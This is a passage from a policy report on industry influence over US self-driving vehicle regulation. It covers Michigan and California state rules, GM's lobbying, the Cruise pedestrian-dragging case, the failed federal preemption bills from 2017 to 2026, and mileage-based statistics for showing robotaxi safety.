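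The carmakers weren't united either. Toyota and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers were neutral on the SAVE bill, while Ford supported the whole package. The House analysis lists no opponents. Even the Michigan Municipal League, which represents local governments, supported the package, although one of the bills barred local fees and regulations on self-driving taxi networks until the end of 2022.

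Michigan's case points to capture on the first three questions of the test. Carmakers asked for specific terms, the law moved their way, and a senior official said that carmakers had developed the text. In Stigler's terms, the manufacturer requirement was a barrier to new competitors. It is less clear that the public was worse off, because Google's objection led legislators to loosen the requirement before the bills became law. Michigan's officials also had their own reason to help carmakers, since they feared losing the industry to other states.

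One of the laws created the Michigan Council on Future Mobility, which had to recommend policies that would keep the state "the world leader" in the technology. The governor would appoint 12 voting members, and five state officials or their designees would also vote. The first members included the head of General Motors' research laboratories and two of the bills' sponsors, Kowall and Rebekah Warren (Michigan Governor's Office, *Gov. Rick Snyder makes appointments to Michigan Council on Future Mobility*, 2017). In 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer appointed another General Motors executive to the council, which had been renamed (Michigan Governor's Office, *Governor Whitmer Makes Appointments to Michigan Council on Future Mobility and Electrification*, 2020).

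The 2016 laws created the council, so it did not write them. Its membership later grew to include Waymo and the United Auto Workers union alongside Ford, General Motors, Stellantis, Toyota and Rivian, according to Michigan Business Network. This gave an advisory role to Waymo, which began as the Google project that Michigan's first draft might have excluded.

### General Motors tries the same bill elsewhere

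General Motors then promoted the original version in other states. By February 2017, legislators in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee had introduced similar bills without Google's compromise, according to *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017). Several legislators told Lowy that the company's lobbyists had asked them to introduce the bills, though Harry Lightsey, a General Motors lobbyist, said the bills were not "being introduced at GM's urging".

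Some of the sponsors had received campaign money from General Motors, in amounts between $2,000 and $3,500. Two of them denied that the money was connected to their bills. The sums are small, and a company may simply give to politicians who already agree with it. More revealingly, a Maryland senator said lobbyists had told him that General Motors would look more favourably on expanding a factory near Baltimore if the state had a suitable law, though he later clarified that the company had made no explicit promise.

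Lightsey defended the restriction on safety grounds, arguing that an unsafe company could damage public acceptance of the whole technology and that carmakers had the experience to protect the public. That is a reasonable argument for testing a company's competence, but being a carmaker is a poor measure of it. Ford and Volvo, also carmakers, joined Waymo, Uber and Lyft in a coalition that opposed the bills. Lyft did so even though General Motors was one of its investors (Yvkoff, 2017, *GM Backing Bills That Could Block Uber, Waymo from Testing Self-Driving Cars*). Audi worried that the bills would exclude cars that still needed a driver ready to take over.

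In January 2017, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey's staff met with General Motors, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and others about a possible bill. State Senator Bob Worsley, a Republican who called the bill "a protectionist measure", said everyone except General Motors opposed it. Faith Winter, a Colorado Democrat, also declined to sponsor a version because she did not want to pick winners and losers.

Companies can therefore be good at exposing each other's attempts to shut out competitors, though they have less reason to object to terms that suit them all. Google asked Michigan to widen the definition of a manufacturer but did not ask the state to check manufacturers' claims about themselves.

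### California's drafts, permits and reports

California's legislature told the DMV to write regulations for both testing and public use. The first testing rules took effect in September 2014, and rules for cars with no human operator followed in April 2018. The DMV published its drafts, which makes it easier to see what companies wanted. The December 2015 draft would have required a licensed driver in every car, and Google publicly said it was gravely disappointed. The 2018 rules allowed driverless cars, as Google had asked, but the DMV spent more than two years on revisions and hearings, and companies still had to get permits.

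The DMV issues one permit for testing with an operator, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. To test with an operator, a company must train its operators and test under controlled conditions before using public roads. Officials can ask for more documents before they decide. By January 2019, dozens of companies could test with an operator, but the DMV had approved only one permit for testing without an operator (Waymo's) and none for public use.

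Companies must also report crashes and, once a year, how often the automated system disengaged and a human took over. Steudle dismissed California's published data as meaningless to anyone but an expert, and said it mostly gave "all the data from one company to another company". More seriously, the NTSB noted that a developer could reduce its disengagements by setting the system to hand over control less readily, which might make testing more dangerous, while a cautious developer might look worse. Even so, the reports gave the public some information about the cars, while Arizona's officials collected none.

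A company that disliked these rules could move its testing to another state. In December 2016, after a dispute with California regulators over permits, Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona, where the transportation department advertised that "no special permits or licensing" were required. California did not drop its permit requirement in response.

California also divides power over robotaxis between two agencies. The DMV decides whether a vehicle may operate on public roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials, whose fire crews had been obstructed by robotaxis. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners in favour, had been a lawyer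 at Cruise. His old job is a reason to be suspicious of his vote, though Waymo received the same permission. Eight days after the vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet because one of its robotaxis had collided with a fire truck.

### The Cruise case

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

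Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that internet problems had probably disrupted it in some of their meetings with officials. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order.

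On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission, and within days Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

Cruise later agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with the Justice Department over a false report to NHTSA. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on it by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. The suspension was therefore probably a far stronger deterrent than the fines.

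The Cruise case is good evidence that binding powers matter after a crash. The DMV could take the cars off the road without winning a lawsuit or proving that they broke a federal standard, and Cruise could not return until it satisfied the DMV. But Arizona's governor had also suspended Uber after the Tempe crash, even though the state had no permit system. California's advantage was that it already had disclosure rules and could punish Cruise for withholding information. Its permits did not prevent the dragging, and its officials still depended on another agency to learn about it.

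The case also undermines Lightsey's 2017 argument that General Motors' long experience justified keeping technology companies out, because Cruise belonged to General Motors.

### Trucks, fire engines and cities in 2026

State rules were still causing disputes in 2026. California had long excluded heavy trucks from its permits. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that Teamsters California sued the DMV in August over new state regulations, as driverless trucks were spreading. The industry says these trucks can save lives and ease a driver shortage. Critics call them dangerous and expect them to eliminate jobs. A Teamsters official had helped write TTAC's advice on workers, but that advice could not force a state to defend its rules, as a lawsuit can.

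San Francisco's leaders looked to Congress for help with robotaxis. Waymo cars had sat idle in heavy traffic on July 4 and malfunctioned during a power outage. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had earlier promoted Waymo's growth in the city, backed a federal bill on how the cars deal with emergency crews, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. The bill would require standard emergency procedures and a 24-hour hotline, and would let officials digitally block the cars from an emergency scene.

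Waymo supported the bill too. Officials said Waymo already did much of what the bill would require, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), so the cost of complying would fall more heavily on competitors that did not. The city's fire chief also welcomed the bill, and a common procedure would help firefighters whatever Waymo's motives are.

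Lurie's support for a federal bill also reflects how little control cities have. California's two state agencies decide which robotaxis operate in San Francisco, and a 2024 bill to give cities more authority failed. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. Companies can fairly argue that a robotaxi should not face new driving rules at every city boundary. But city employees are often the first to discover that a car has blocked a fire engine, and a state ban can leave no local authority able to enforce a remedy. By July 2026, San Francisco was considering fines for companies whose cars impede emergency crews.

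### Why the states are hard to compare

A test car killed a woman in Arizona, which had hardly any oversight. The NTSB found, from a detailed investigation of that one crash, that the state's insufficient oversight contributed to it. The death alone doesn't show that stricter oversight would have saved her, and comparing crash totals between the three states would be much weaker evidence than the NTSB's investigation.

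Companies choose where to test, so if careless companies avoid states that require permits, those states will have fewer crashes even if their officials never catch a mistake. Roads, weather and miles driven also differ among states. State records can be even more misleading, because a state that collects no reports will appear to have had no problems.

Rules also change in response to crashes, which makes it hard to tell what caused any later improvement. Pennsylvania issued guidance after the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. When Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania, it put a second person in the test car, although the guidance did not require one at the low speeds Uber chose. A simple comparison might credit the guidance for a precaution that Uber took because of the death in Tempe.

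A better study would follow one company's cars before and after a state changed its rules, counting miles as well as crashes and accounting for software updates. In 2019, the NTSB found no comprehensive studies of whether state regulations made testing safer, and warned that even California's and Pennsylvania's policies might not be the best approach.

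## What happened when Congress tried to replace state self-driving laws with federal ones?

Members of Congress have tried since 2017 to pass a law overriding many state rules on self-driving cars. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 without opposition, but it never became law, and neither did the versions that followed in 2020 and 2021. A fourth attempt, in 2026, passed a subcommittee by one vote.

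### The 2017 bills

States can write their own rules on how an ADS drives because NHTSA has no standard on that subject. The SELF DRIVE Act, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2017), would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal ones. This ban would have applied even where no federal rule existed. States would have kept control of registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law, as long as they did not use those powers to unreasonably restrict vehicle design or performance.

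Under the Senate's AV START Act, manufacturers would instead have sent DOT a safety evaluation report on subjects such as cybersecurity and crash protection, and states could no longer have regulated those subjects, according to the official summary on govinfo. Company reports would have replaced state rules even if DOT never set its own standards.

Both bills would also have let companies sell many more vehicles that did not meet every federal standard. The existing limit was 2,500 a year per manufacturer. The House bill would have raised it in steps from 25,000 to 100,000. It would also have required companies to report all known crashes involving exempted vehicles, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The Senate Commerce Committee originally proposed limits of 50,000 in the first year, 75,000 in the second and 100,000 after that, but cut them to 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000 before approving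 the bill.

In return, the House bill would have required DOT to write a rule making every developer certify how it was addressing safety. Until that rule was ready, developers would have had to send NHTSA the safety letters described in the 2016 policy. Six days after the House vote, DOT published guidance that dropped the letters. The bill, which died more than a year later, would now have required more of companies than their own regulator did.

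The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote* criticised the bill for this and for leaving manufacturers subject to both federal standards and product liability lawsuits. The institute thought Congress should "pick one or the other".

### The councils Congress would have created

Section 9 of the House bill, reproduced in *House Report 115-294*, would have created a Highly Automated Vehicle Advisory Council inside NHTSA. The Secretary of Transportation would have appointed people from business, universities, state and local government, safety and consumer groups, engineering, unions and environmental organisations, plus someone from NHTSA. Each subcommittee would have had 15 to 30 members. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would have applied, but the bill did not limit companies' share of the seats.

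A Democrat had proposed a similar council in a separate bill, LegiScan's *US HB3404* (2017), the day before the House committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act. DOT already had an advisory committee on automation, ACAT, but it had not met for six months. A council written into law would have been harder for a Secretary to ignore or abolish, though the Secretary could still have rejected its advice.

The Senate bill's Technical Safety Committee had a narrower job, and opponents disliked its timetable. Car and Driver's *Safety Advocates Sound Alarm on AV START Act* (2018) reported that the committee would have five years to develop policies and standards, and that DOT would have to wait three years before setting standards on data collection. One critic called the bill "basically a blank check to an industry not ready to police itself" because it would have displaced state rules in the meantime.

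### Why the House agreed and the Senate did not

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act unanimously on July 27, 2017. JD Supra (2017) listed four changes from the subcommittee's draft, including a new duty for manufacturers to tell customers how they use personal data. House leaders then brought up the bill under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Republican Study Committee, *H.R. 3388 — SELF DRIVE Act*, 2017). The House passed it by voice vote.

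The bill accommodated most of the groups that might have fought it. It still allowed lawsuits, and it left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters union wanted. The main complaints at this stage, before anyone had died in a crash with an Uber test car, came from the states. Groups representing governors, legislators, highway officials and motor vehicle administrators wrote to the House twice while members considered the bill, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' summary, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017).

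The Senate Commerce Committee approved AV START that October. But the full Senate normally passes a bill quickly only if every senator consents. Otherwise, supporters usually need 60 votes and several days of scarce floor time. A small group of Democrats withheld consent. In March 2018, Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal, Edward Markey, Kirsten Gillibrand and Tom Udall objected in a letter that the bill would override state safety rules even if no federal rules ever replaced them. Their concern became much harder to dismiss after the Tempe crash that same month, which happened in a state that had not asked Uber for a safety plan.

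Business groups and trial lawyers also disagreed about lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed AV START and asked senators to protect companies from inconsistent state liability rules and "entrepreneurial plaintiffs' lawyers". The trial lawyers' association wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration.

The bill's sponsors, Republican John Thune and Democrat Gary Peters, made a last attempt to pass it in December 2018. Their staff circulated a revised draft, which the Eno Center for Transportation (2018) published. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2018), the changes included stronger safety reports, which had to cover how Level 3 cars keep their drivers attentive, and a clarification that manufacturers could not use a clause on switching off human controls to avoid the exemption process. The changes did not win over enough opponents, and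 the bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

In *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, “AV START”*, the Eno Center for Transportation pointed to significant conflicts between the House and Senate bills over preemption and exemptions. The chambers would have had to settle these even if the Senate had passed its bill.

The later revivals got nowhere. The 2021 version, introduced in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 3711, even included the same advisory council.

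### The safety case in the 2026 bill

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a new draft in January 2026. On February 5, Latta introduced a revised version, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would not create an advisory council. Its main new requirement is that manufacturers develop a safety case before selling a vehicle with an ADS.

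The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the vehicle can drive, and the company's hazard analysis and criteria for acceptable performance. It would also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding appropriately to pedestrians, recognising emergency crews, obeying traffic law and stopping safely when something fails. DOT would have until September 30, 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would have to send Congress an explanation.

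The safety case would be far more detailed than the voluntary self-assessments, which companies could fill with marketing. But a company would have to give it to NHTSA only on request, and would not need approval before selling the vehicle. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called it "problematic" that companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely. In this respect the bill is weaker than the 2016 policy, under which NHTSA expected a letter four months before testing began.

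The bill also faces a legal difficulty, because federal vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms" and courts enforce this strictly. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that the competencies depend on words such as "sufficient", "appropriately" and "likely". If NHTSA rejected a safety case because a car did not respond "appropriately" to cyclists, the manufacturer could argue that its own idea of what was appropriate was equally reasonable. The bill lets DOT define the competencies more precisely, but does not require it to.

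Other clauses would make it easier to build cars without steering wheels. No federal standard could require manual controls intended only for a human driver, as long as passengers could order the car to stop and get out. DOT could also let companies carry paying passengers in test vehicles that do not meet every standard, within limits it sets. The bill leaves the general exemption limit at 2,500, though Sidley noted that Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had a separate draft that would raise it to 90,000.

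### Crash reports

The bill would replace the Standing General Order with a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository, but only for automated driving. Companies would still have to report the serious crashes the order covers, such as those involving a death, a deployed air bag or a towed vehicle, but they would no longer have to file monthly reports on less serious crashes.

Companies would also report every quarter how many miles their vehicles had driven with the system on. TTAC had complained that nobody could calculate crash rates without this figure, so the requirement would be an improvement. But it would expire after five years, and there may well be many more of these vehicles by then.

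Companies currently have five days to report a serious crash. Under the bill, they would have 30 days from the crash or 10 days from learning about it, whichever is later. NHTSA's reasons for relaxing its earlier one-day deadline do not justify allowing a month, because its staff sometimes need to investigate while evidence is still available.

### What states would lose and keep

Under the bill, once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state or city could prohibit it from selling an automated vehicle or introducing one into interstate commerce. The bill would probably override a state ban on vehicles without a human driver, but its effect on state permits is less clear. Sidley thought the bill would override much existing state regulation but might still let states regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence. Courts would have to decide case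 by case.

As worded, the bill would let a manufacturer override a state's prohibition by writing a safety case that neither the state nor NHTSA had reviewed. A safety case that left out required contents would not count, but a state that suspected an omission would have no right under the bill to see the document.

States also could not require companies to report crashes covered by the federal repository unless the state's requirement was identical to the federal one. State agencies could get the repository's information but could not disclose confidential business information. A state could apparently still require reports of minor bumps, which the repository does not cover, but could not set its own deadline for reporting deaths. California's annual reports on disengagements would probably survive too.

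The Cruise case shows how much the reporting clause could matter. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits 22 days after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Under the 2026 bill, Cruise's federal report would not have been due until day 30, and California could not have required an earlier one. The department might still have learned of the dragging from another agency, as it did in 2023, but it would have had less power to question the company.

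Under the bill, states would keep their authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, the environment and general consumer protection. They could also keep their laws on how dealers and manufacturers sell and repair cars. Injured people could still sue, because complying with the federal requirements would not exempt a company from common-law liability. The bill does not mention arbitration, so this may not help a passenger who has agreed to it.

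### How the bill changed between January and February

Latta and Dingell's discussion draft is dated January 5, a month before Latta introduced the bill. Comparing the two shows which way the negotiations were going.

| Subject | January draft | Introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for crash reports (the later date applies) | 20 days after the crash or 7 days after notice | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice |
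| Crash with a police report but no other trigger | Company must report it | No report |
| Whether the car was outside its intended conditions | Company must report it | Not listed |
| Mileage reports | Five years, and DOT could add two | Five years |
| Company's safety management | Optional part of the safety case | Not mentioned |
| Switching off human controls while the system drives | Only if a person could quickly regain control | No such condition |
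| Powers that states keep | No list | Listed |
| Whether the ADS counts as the driver | Yes, in brackets | Not mentioned |

Most of the changes to reporting and vehicle design favoured companies. The list of powers gave states some protection. The clause on who counts as the driver was in brackets, which suggests that its drafters had not settled it. It could have affected who pays after a crash, so its removal is unsurprising.

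The section on safety management was optional, but its loss matters because the NTSB's main criticism of Uber was about how the company managed safety. A safety case under the introduced bill would describe a car's sensors in detail but might not reveal such problems.

The edits also left mistakes. When the drafters deleted the optional section, the list of competencies moved from paragraph 5 to paragraph 4. The text still requires the safety case to address the competencies "listed in paragraph (5)", but that paragraph is now about a report to Congress. A committee could easily fix the reference, but the error suggests the text was not ready.

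It is unclear who asked for each change. Dingell said at the January 13 hearing that some interested groups still had concerns. The published texts are good evidence that the bill moved toward companies' position on crash reporting, but weak evidence that companies caused the shift.

### The vote on February 10

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11. Dingell had withdrawn as a sponsor and voted against it, though she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. Smart Cities Dive attributed the opposition to preemption and to what some members saw as inadequate data reporting. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said it would "take time to get this right". Guthrie agreed that the bill needed more work but pointed to a deadline of September 30, when the law funding roads and public transport was due to expire.

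The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, wanted national standards that would support "safe and immediate deployment". Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for the bill and unions had resisted it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on robotaxis that stop unexpectedly and obstruct emergency crews, which the repository would collect only if there was also a serious crash.

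Trial lawyers got much of the blame for slow progress. Carney (2026), in the Washington Examiner article *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from car accident injuries and deaths the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Lawyers do have a financial interest in crashes, but that does not explain why Dingell voted no. She had worked on these bills for nine years and represents a state full of carmakers. And the bill already preserved the right to sue.

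### Driverless trucks

A separate bill on driverless trucks got much further. In May 2026, the House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, by 62 votes to 2. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe its section on automated trucks and buses. (Despite their title, only the committee had passed it.)

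The bill would give DOT two years to develop a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. This is a clearer target than the absence of "unreasonable risk", although TTAC found in 2024 that good figures on comparable human driving were hard to find. The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws covers automated trucks.

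Workers and safety officials would gain more from this bill than from the SELF DRIVE Act:

- A person would have to be on board when a truck carried placarded hazardous materials, or when a vehicle carried mainly children.
- Remote drivers would have to be in the United States and hold commercial licences, and limits on working hours would apply to them.
- A committee including unions, companies, police, safety advocates, insurers and researchers would recommend further rules.

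At ACAT's 2017 meeting, union and trucking representatives had both raised concerns about driverless trucks carrying hazardous cargo, but there is no evidence that their discussion influenced the bill.

Committee members voted 62–2 on $580 billion of transport spending, and few would have opposed all of it because of one section, so the vote does not prove that they agreed about driverless trucks. Safety groups objected that the section would weaken truck safety standards and allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles, as Wilson (2026) summarises in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

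### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill has become law. In June, FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the February vote as that bill's last action and only Republicans as cosponsors. The Energy and Commerce Committee left major self-driving provisions out of the vehicle bill it did approve.

The full House has not voted on BUILD America 250 either. Congress instead extended the existing transport law until December 11, according to the American Public Transportation Association's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) thought a House vote was unlikely before the new Congress begins in January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he is "not starting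 from scratch", so the truck provisions may return in much the same form. The SELF DRIVE Act's prospects are worse because it lost its only Democratic sponsor and would need approval from a committee that Democrats will run.

Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco. Waymo and San Francisco's leaders both backed this narrower bill on robotaxis and emergency crews.

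### The case for one national rule

A robotaxi company uses the same software in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a truck may cross several states in a day. If each state demands different equipment or different evidence of safety, engineers spend time on compliance instead of on the software. NHTSA can also afford specialists that a small state cannot, and it has crash data from the whole country. The Chamber of Commerce therefore asked for a single set of federal standards, and Garcetti, the mayor of Los Angeles, saw some of the same advantages.

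State rules can serve purposes other than safety, such as limiting competition. General Motors tried to persuade several states to restrict who could run self-driving fleets, which might have kept Waymo and Uber out. A federal law could have prevented such restrictions by letting any company with a good safety case compete.

Delay may also lead to avoidable deaths if automated vehicles are much safer than human drivers and states keep them out for poor reasons. This is a strong argument, but it depends on evidence about each company's vehicles. A good safety record at Waymo is little evidence that a new competitor's vehicles are safe, and the 2026 bill would let either company into every state as soon as that company had written its own safety case.

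### The case for waiting until a federal standard exists

Under existing law, federal standards for how an ADS drives would displace any state standards that differed from them. Claims Journal reported in July that the administration was developing such standards. Once a federal standard exists, companies could get much of the uniformity they want without a new act of Congress. Preemption in the SELF DRIVE Act would mainly bring that uniformity sooner.

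Federal work on automated driving has usually been slow. NHTSA finished one rule specific to it in eight years, and the 2026 bill gives DOT four years just to recommend which new standards might be necessary. If Congress removed state authority before NHTSA finished a demanding standard, companies would have less reason to help finish it, and states could not set their own rules in the meantime.

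State and city officials also tend to find problems first, as San Francisco's firefighters did when robotaxis blocked their engines. When states try different approaches, regulators can at least learn which ones work, though nobody has studied this properly yet.

Companies can fairly reply that they could wait forever for a federal standard, because NHTSA may never finish one. A better compromise would set NHTSA a firm deadline and let federal law displace state rules on each subject only when the federal standard for that subject takes effect. It would also help to require NHTSA to review a company's safety case before that safety case could override a state's decision.

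### What repeated defeat means for capture

Companies have wanted national preemption since at least 2017 but have failed to get it, even though powerful legislators in both parties supported them and Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2017–18 and again in 2025–26. This attempt stops at question two of the four-question test, because industry asked for a change and the law did not change. The repeated failure of one of the industry's main requests is evidence against the view that it simply controls self-driving policy.

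AV START failed partly because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and a few senators were able to stop it. It also faced organised opposition from unions that feared losing jobs, trial lawyers who feared losing their clients' claims and their own fees, and states that feared losing authority. These groups were protecting the public or themselves, and often both. Industry seems to have less influence when other groups are well organised and know what is at stake.

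But the defeats did companies only limited harm. Without a federal law, companies still certify their own vehicles, face no national driving standard, and don't have to give NHTSA a safety case. They also got part of what they wanted from NHTSA. While Congress was failing to raise the exemption limit, the agency made exemptions more flexible and planned changes to standards that impede cars without manual controls. Agency actions like these attract far less attention than a Senate vote.

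The failed bills also fit badly with Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture, because they combined weaker state control with new federal duties. The 2017 House bill would have required safety letters when NHTSA was dropping them, and the 2026 bill would require mileage reports that no federal order has required. Blocking preemption protected the states' powers, but it also left the public without those reports.

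## What did regulators gain from industry expertise, and what influence came with it?

Neither NHTSA nor Congress has required companies to report how far their driverless vehicles travel, so regulators who want to compare those vehicles with human drivers depend on figures that companies choose to publish. Regulators have also taken definitions and methods from committees full of industry engineers, and they hire from the same small pool of experts as the developers. Each of these practices gave companies influence, but regulators also gained knowledge that would have been hard to get elsewhere.

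### How far must a fleet drive to prove that it is safe?

Deaths are rare per mile, even with human drivers, so measuring a death rate takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

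Suppose a fleet is exactly that deadly. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of driving n miles without one is that number raised to the power n. The chance shrinks as the fleet drives further, and falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that gets this far without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the death rate per mile.)

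In 2016, Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its vehicles safe by test-driving them before release. They calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to provide that proof. Google then had 55 test vehicles, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. At millions of miles a week, it must have passed the 275 million threshold soon afterwards. That threshold depends on the death rate used as the benchmark. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts the 2024 US rate at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate the threshold is only about 250 million miles, which Waymo had already driven by June.

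But the calculation assumes that nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles stopped at a San Francisco intersection, including an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have had failures. With one death, the required mileage rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two, to about 578 million.

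Measuring the death rate itself takes much more driving. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in around 96 deaths, before its death rate could be estimated within 20%. Waymo has driven about 3% of that distance. Other estimates are also in the billions of miles, though *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when fatal crashes are very few.

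The national death rate is a poor benchmark for robotaxis because it includes deaths on motorcycles, rural roads and freeways. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes in the areas where it drives, but says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. A company can therefore produce useful evidence on injuries long before it can do so on deaths, but it has to put its vehicles on the road first.

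Before then, regulators have to judge simulations, track tests and the company's own safety case. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but an outsider cannot repeat the test without Waymo's software.

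### Who wrote the definitions and methods?

Four contributions have mattered most:

| Contribution | Who wrote it | Who paid | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, the levels of driving automation | SAE's On-Road Automated Driving Committee | Largely the members' employers | The text, but often not a company's reasons for choosing a level |
| UL 4600, a standard for safety cases | Philip Koopman led the drafting and a UL panel voted on it | UL and the panel members' employers | The text, but usually not a company's full safety case |
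| The RAVE checklist for crash comparisons | 15 researchers, seven of them from developers | The disclosure statement names no funder | The whole method |
| Waymo's crash comparisons | Waymo's own researchers | Waymo | The crash records and calculations, but not the true mileage |

SAE first published J3016, its six-level scale of driving automation, in 2014. NHTSA had its own five-level scale but switched to SAE's in its 2016 policy, and federal officials and many states have used SAE's since. This saved regulators a lot of work and gave them the same vocabulary as engineers in other countries. The engineers on SAE's committee take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, although their employers generally pay for their time. FACA does not cover the committee, so the public has no right to attend its meetings or see its minutes.

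The definitions had legal consequences. Under J3016, a system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well it drives. In 2020 and 2021, Tesla told California's DMV that the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2 because a human had to supervise it. California's testing rules therefore did not apply, and Tesla did not have to report how often drivers took over. The classification was reasonable under the definition, but it meant a company could stay outside the rules through how it described its product's purpose. The line between Level 2 and Level 3 also determines which crashes companies must report to NHTSA.

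UL, a safety standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard lists what a company's safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. A regulator can use it to spot hazards that a company has left out. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting, had a commercial interest in the subject because he had co-founded a company that sold safety services to developers. He has also been one of the industry's most persistent critics.

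### The crash-rate checklist

In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington for two days to discuss how to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Some of them then wrote *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of 15 recommendations. Four of the 15 authors worked for Waymo, two for Cruise and one for the truck developer Torc. Four came from insurers or the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and four from universities and research institutes. The recommendations look like the best practices that Waymo's co-chief executive recommended to DOT in her TTAC comment.

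The checklist deals with mistakes that are easy to make. Companies have to report even minor robotaxi collisions to NHTSA, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Comparing all reported robotaxi collisions with police records would make robotaxis look much more dangerous than they are. Researchers should therefore compare similar crashes, such as those in which an air bag deployed.

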